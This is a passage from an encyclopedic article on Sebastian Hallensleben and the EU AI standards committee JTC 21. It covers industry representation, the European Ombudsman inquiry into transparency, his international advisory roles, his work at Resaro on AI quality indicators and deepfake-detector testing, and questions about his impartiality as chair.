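In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members (Euronews, 2025). Of the 143 members, 55% represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of all members.

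The European Commission answered with a different figure, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. In its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because the campaigners put consultants with industry, while a self-employed consultant could have answered the questionnaire as an independent. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a closed platform that shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission itself holds no official figures.

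The Commission also defended the presence of industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. That justifies a large share for industry but doesn't settle how large. Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, since the national bodies have the votes and a few well-prepared experts can do most of the drafting. Some of the other interests hold useful positions. SBS leads the group behind the risk and quality management standards, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. The EU helps pay for this work. ANEC, the consumer organisation, receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, for standards in all fields. But the Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such organisations to take part.

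### The Ombudsman case

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. One reason was that the European Commission (2025) had told the group it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards organisations produce. She found this hard to reconcile with case law that requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

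In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but rejected most of the demands. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the public has no overriding right to see the drafts and minutes. It said that releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards through the national bodies. It added that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

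CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about JTC 21, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The point about conflicts of interest is sound, but it applies to only one of the demands; publishing an expert's employer excludes nobody. The legal argument is also hard to reconcile with Hallensleben's view of legitimacy, because under it outsiders can read the finished rule but not the discussion that produced it.

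In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness but left important questions about transparency unanswered. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

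The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission, but did not endorse the secrecy around the standards' development. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request for more transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

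### Criticism of the committee and of its chair

Most of this criticism concerns choices made by other bodies rather than by Hallensleben. The Ombudsman investigated the Commission, the technical boards adopted the October 2025 measures, and CEN and CENELEC wrote the confidentiality rules. No available source accuses him of favouring a company or a country.

It is fairer to criticize Hallensleben's forecasts, because a chair can't force experts to agree but can tell companies how uncertain a date is. In a June 2024 talk, he presented the end of 2025 as the latest date for publication, but also listed four reasons why the work might run late.

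His job at Resaro also raises a question about impartiality, since standards that call for more testing could bring a testing company more business. He has been open about the job, which appears under his name beside the chairmanship. But in a talk in Nicosia, he moved from JTC 21's work to slides from a "Resaro company deck", which argued for measuring AI quality mainly through automated technical tests. Listeners could easily have mistaken the company's position for the committee's. There is no public evidence that he has used the chairmanship to help Resaro.

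## International advisory roles and the move to Resaro

Hallensleben's international work on AI began before JTC 21 existed. In a comment to CEN-CENELEC (2025), he traced his AI standards work back to SEG 10, an ethics group at the IEC that he led with a Chinese colleague. He also took posts at the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the Partnership on AI. These posts, which his speaker biographies often call "roles", range from chairing a group to observing one.

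| Body | His position | Dates | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SEG 10 | Joint convenor | Until July 2021 | Finished |
| OECD expert network | Co-chair on risk and accountability; member of the groups on AI incidents and AI futures | Co-chair by 2023 | Co-chair in January 2026 |
| Council of Europe, Committee on AI | Observer | By July 2023 | Unclear |
| UNESCO, AI ethics experts | Member | By July 2023 | Unclear; missing from a 2024 biography |
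| Partnership on AI, Policy Steering Committee | Member | By 2024 | Unclear |

Hallensleben listed only the OECD role among these posts in his January 2026 slides. His profile for the September forum in Brussels, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, still mentions the Council of Europe and the Partnership on AI. But its text closely matches his 2024 biography for the Cannes festival, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, so it is weak evidence that he still holds either role.

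### What the advisory groups did

SEG 10 dealt with ethics in autonomous systems and AI. ANSI's *Ethics in Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2019), a call for American participants, lists the group's tasks as finding ethical issues in the IEC's technical work, writing guidelines for IEC committees and advising the board that manages the standards. The IEC wanted philosophers, social scientists and regulators to join its usual engineers. Hallensleben convened the group with Tangli Liu of CESI, a Chinese standards institute. It delivered its final report in July 2021, a month after CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. The public record doesn't show which IEC committees used the group's advice.

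Hallensleben worked in ONE.AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, which wrote a framework for classifying AI systems by their effects on public policy. His OECD profile links to a public session on 6 February 2021, where the experts tried the draft's four dimensions on real systems and asked for comments. The OECD published the final version in 2022 with five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and its task and output. A policymaker classifying a credit-scoring tool would record whom it affects, where its data comes from and whether it makes the decision or only advises.

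The network also worked on how to assess the danger a system poses, which classification doesn't show. A 2023 conference biography, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists him as co-chair of the group on classification and risk assessment. By July of that year, he was using the title co-chair for risk and accountability. No available source shows which parts of the framework he wrote or what the risk group published because of him.

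Hallensleben had less power at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In his 2023 slides, he lists an observer's seat on its Committee on AI among VDE's activities. Observers could comment, but only states could vote. The committee negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024.

The same slides list him as a member of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the subject in November 2021, but it is unclear whether he joined the group before or after that, or what he did in it.

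The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its Policy Steering Committee advises it on AI governance. The organisation's *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee* lists Hallensleben under both CEN/CENELEC and VDE, alongside members from Microsoft, the BBC and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The organisation deliberately chose members who would disagree. Hallensleben's contribution to the committee isn't public.

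### Resaro

Resaro, a company founded in Singapore, tests AI systems that other companies build. Its membership entry at the Partnership on AI describes tools for checking the performance, safety and security of "dual-use" systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It also works on products such as customer service chatbots.

In 2025 the company opened a second headquarters in Munich. Resaro (2025) announced the opening together with the appointments of Olly Salzmann, a former partner at Deloitte Germany, as head of the German company and Hallensleben as Chief Trust Officer. The announcement does not list duties. According to ETSI's biography, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, he works on establishing what AI systems can really do and on standards for measuring their quality in particular uses. His public work for Resaro consists mainly of essays, talks and a paper on testing deepfake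 detectors.

### Compliance as a baseline

In *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, Hallensleben (2025) makes his case with an imaginary visit to a car dealer. The customer asks about speed, safety and running costs, and the dealer answers that the car is fast, meets every regulation and is very cheap to run. No customer would accept those answers. Buyers assume that any car on sale is legal and choose between cars by fuel consumption, stopping distance or crash-test rating, which an independent party can measure.

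Buyers of AI have few such figures, and those available usually describe the underlying model, while buyers need to know how the whole product will perform. A company that builds its own AI has a similar problem, because its engineers need to know when the system is good enough to release. Hallensleben concludes in his January 2026 slides that compliance "is not a quality feature".

He doesn't think AI needs entirely new methods. In Sifted's 2025 panel discussion *Quality is key*, he said that a factory worker wants a robot to help rather than harm, whether or not AI controls it. In his view, procurement departments already know how to request and compare offers and lack only the measurements.

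The argument is strongest for the many AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The Act places few technical requirements on them, so a buyer learns little from knowing that they comply. For high-risk systems, the comparison with cars is less convincing. Car buyers can take legality for granted because authorities have approved cars against detailed rules for decades. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and most of the standards are unfinished, so buyers can't yet assume that every product complies.

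### Six conditions for a quality standard

In Nicosia, Hallensleben gave six conditions for a standard that describes AI quality. His 2025 essay has a seventh, compatibility with catalogues of standard AI tasks. The table applies the first six to deepfake detection. It draws partly on an index for defence users in *A systematic approach to evaluating deepfake defence systems*, which Hallensleben co-wrote with Lin, Chin and two others.

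| Condition | Reason | Deepfake detection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to a group of similar uses | A good chatbot and a good drone landing system have little in common | Defence users need a detector that works against an adversary |
| A shared, precise language | Business, governance and technical teams must agree on what they want | "Robustness" could mean how well the detector copes with compressed video |
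| About two dozen indicators | A single number hides too much, and a hundred confuse people | The index has six: accuracy; robustness; transparency; stability and bias; adaptability and updates; speed and throughput |
| A handful of quality levels | Quality is not a matter of yes or no | Resaro's general method uses five levels |
| Mostly automated technical tests | Documents alone don't show how a system performs | Testers use over 3,000 deepfakes found in circulation, plus fakes made for the purpose |
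| Compatible with existing rules and standards | One test can also supply evidence of compliance | Results could support an AI Act file for a civilian detector; the Act exempts purely military systems |

The first condition matters a great deal for deepfakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. In a test of 10,000 clips, half of them fake, it raises 4,750 alarms, and about 95% of them are correct. If a newsroom receives 10,000 clips and only 100 are fake, the same detector catches 90 fakes but also flags 495 genuine clips, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. A newsroom that relied on the high score from the first test would greatly overestimate how often the alarms are right.

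The two sets of test material also complement each other. Fakes in circulation show what people encounter, but testers may not know how they were made. With their own fakes, testers can choose the technique, vary one thing at a time and add the kind of processing a clip goes through before it reaches a user. They can also keep making new ones, which matters because developers can tune a detector to an old test set. *Tech Highlights*, from Cap Vista, the investment arm of Singapore's defence technology agency, presents the ability to generate fakes as a main feature of Resaro's platform.

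Hallensleben's figure of two dozen indicators is a judgement about what people can handle, and he cites no study to support it. His own deepfake index has a quarter as many, so the right number probably depends on the use. Automated tests can measure speed and accuracy well, but they can't fully establish whether a supplier will keep updating its detector, because that depends partly on the company.

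The approach keeps the graded indicators of his earlier method, VCIO, but relies much more on tests than on documents. Testing outcomes addresses a criticism Hallensleben had already made of standards that concentrate on procedure. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report on the influence of large technology companies, he says that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

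The shared language, however, is meant for teams inside the organisation that buys or builds the system. People affected by the system, such as someone whose genuine video a detector flags as fake, have no part in choosing the indicators or the level that counts as good enough. The VCIO report had called for those affected to help negotiate such choices.

### Use of the quality index

Resaro calls its method the AI Solutions Quality Index, or ASQI. In May 2026, Resaro and the Partnership on AI published a report on the method, the fourth in a joint series. According to Tech Touch Asia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026), the two organisations say buyers rely on suppliers' benchmark scores and demonstrations because the market lacks an independent quality framework, not because buyers are careless. They also say that custom tests are expensive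 and hard to repeat on a large scale.

The report includes cases from public administration, public safety and legal services. According to the same account, the index gave buyers a clearer basis for a decision than suppliers' benchmarks in all of these cases, and showed what needed improvement. This assessment comes from the organisations promoting the method. A stronger test would compare the grades with how the systems later performed in use, but no such comparison is public.

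Much of Hallensleben's essay, including the car comparison, also appears in nearly the same words in *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency.

### The Shanghai keynotes

Hallensleben spoke as chair of JTC 21 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai two years in a row. On 26 July 2025 he talked mainly about the AI Act. He said that harmonised standards give developers legal certainty, and that Europe needs some standards of its own that are compatible with international ones.

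In July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), Hallensleben described a shift in European standardisation from "regulatory alignment towards market empowerment". He said the next phase would expand towards measurable quality, testing methods and quality indicators for particular uses. He and other JTC 21 representatives also discussed possible cooperation on testing with Chinese standards bodies, including CESI, his former co-convenor's institute.

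In the second speech, Hallensleben spoke on behalf of JTC 21 and discussed the subject of his work at Resaro. CEN-CENELEC's account does not mention Resaro or name a JTC 21 project on quality indicators. The technical boards' 2025 freeze on new projects had left the committee little room to start one.

### The AI Trust Alliance, KI Park and the Digital Trust Convention

The AI Trust Alliance grew out of the Franco-German label agreement of October 2022. Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* lists nearly 50 partners in the French network and ten in the German one, including Bosch, Siemens and the testing company TÜV SÜD. Under the plan in Hallensleben's 2023 slides, a company would join the Alliance, sign a licence and register its product. It would then either assess the product itself or hire an approved auditor. Products that passed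 could carry the label and would appear in a public database.

In January 2026, more than three years after the agreement, Hallensleben still described the Alliance's members in his slides as "current stakeholders in the discussions". By then he wanted to widen its scope from trustworthiness to quality. He grouped it with the AI Act's voluntary codes of conduct, as a way to help companies compete once they had complied with the law. There is no public sign that the label scheme has started.

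While at VDE, Hallensleben also chaired a committee on AI and digital trust at EUREL, a federation of European electrical engineering associations. The committee's aims included making the internet more resistant to bots and deceptive AI content, and building systems for proving identity. He started the Digital Trust Convention as well. An older biography, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists him as its chair during his VDE years, and he was still its programme chair in January 2026.

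He is also principal adviser on digital trust at KI Park, a Berlin association that Salzmann co-founded. His OECD profile mentions a "Moonshot" project there on trust systems that protect privacy. The public record doesn't show what the project or the convention has produced.

### Chairing JTC 21 while working for Resaro

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a committee chair must "maintain strict impartiality" and set aside their national point of view. The chair has no vote, and the members can decide by majority if the committee can't reach consensus. A chair may represent CEN and CENELEC at other organisations' meetings only with the agreement of the technical board's chair. The clauses on the chair's appointment and duties do not mention employers.

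Under these rules, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC appoint the chair of a joint committee such as JTC 21 on the nomination of its secretariat, in this case Danish Standards. CEN's training slides instead leave the appointment to the committee, but the rules carry more weight, so the boards probably appointed Hallensleben. A term lasts up to six years, and the boards can extend it by up to three years at a time. If he took the post when JTC 21 began in June 2021, a full first term would end in mid-2027.

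Resaro mentioned Hallensleben's chairmanship of JTC 21 when it announced his appointment, and his essay on quality gives both titles. The Sifted panel introduced him only as Resaro's Chief Trust Officer, while CEN-CENELEC's reports from Shanghai identified him only as chair of JTC 21. *Generative AI and international standardization*, a journal article he submitted in October 2024, gives his affiliation as JTC 21 chair and "Independent Scholar" (Hallensleben, 2025).

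No available source criticises him for holding both posts. *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, objects to the number of industry experts in JTC 21 and to consultants who don't disclose their clients. It quotes him as saying that large companies typically have more resources than non-profit groups, but it doesn't discuss his employment. He joined Resaro the same year.
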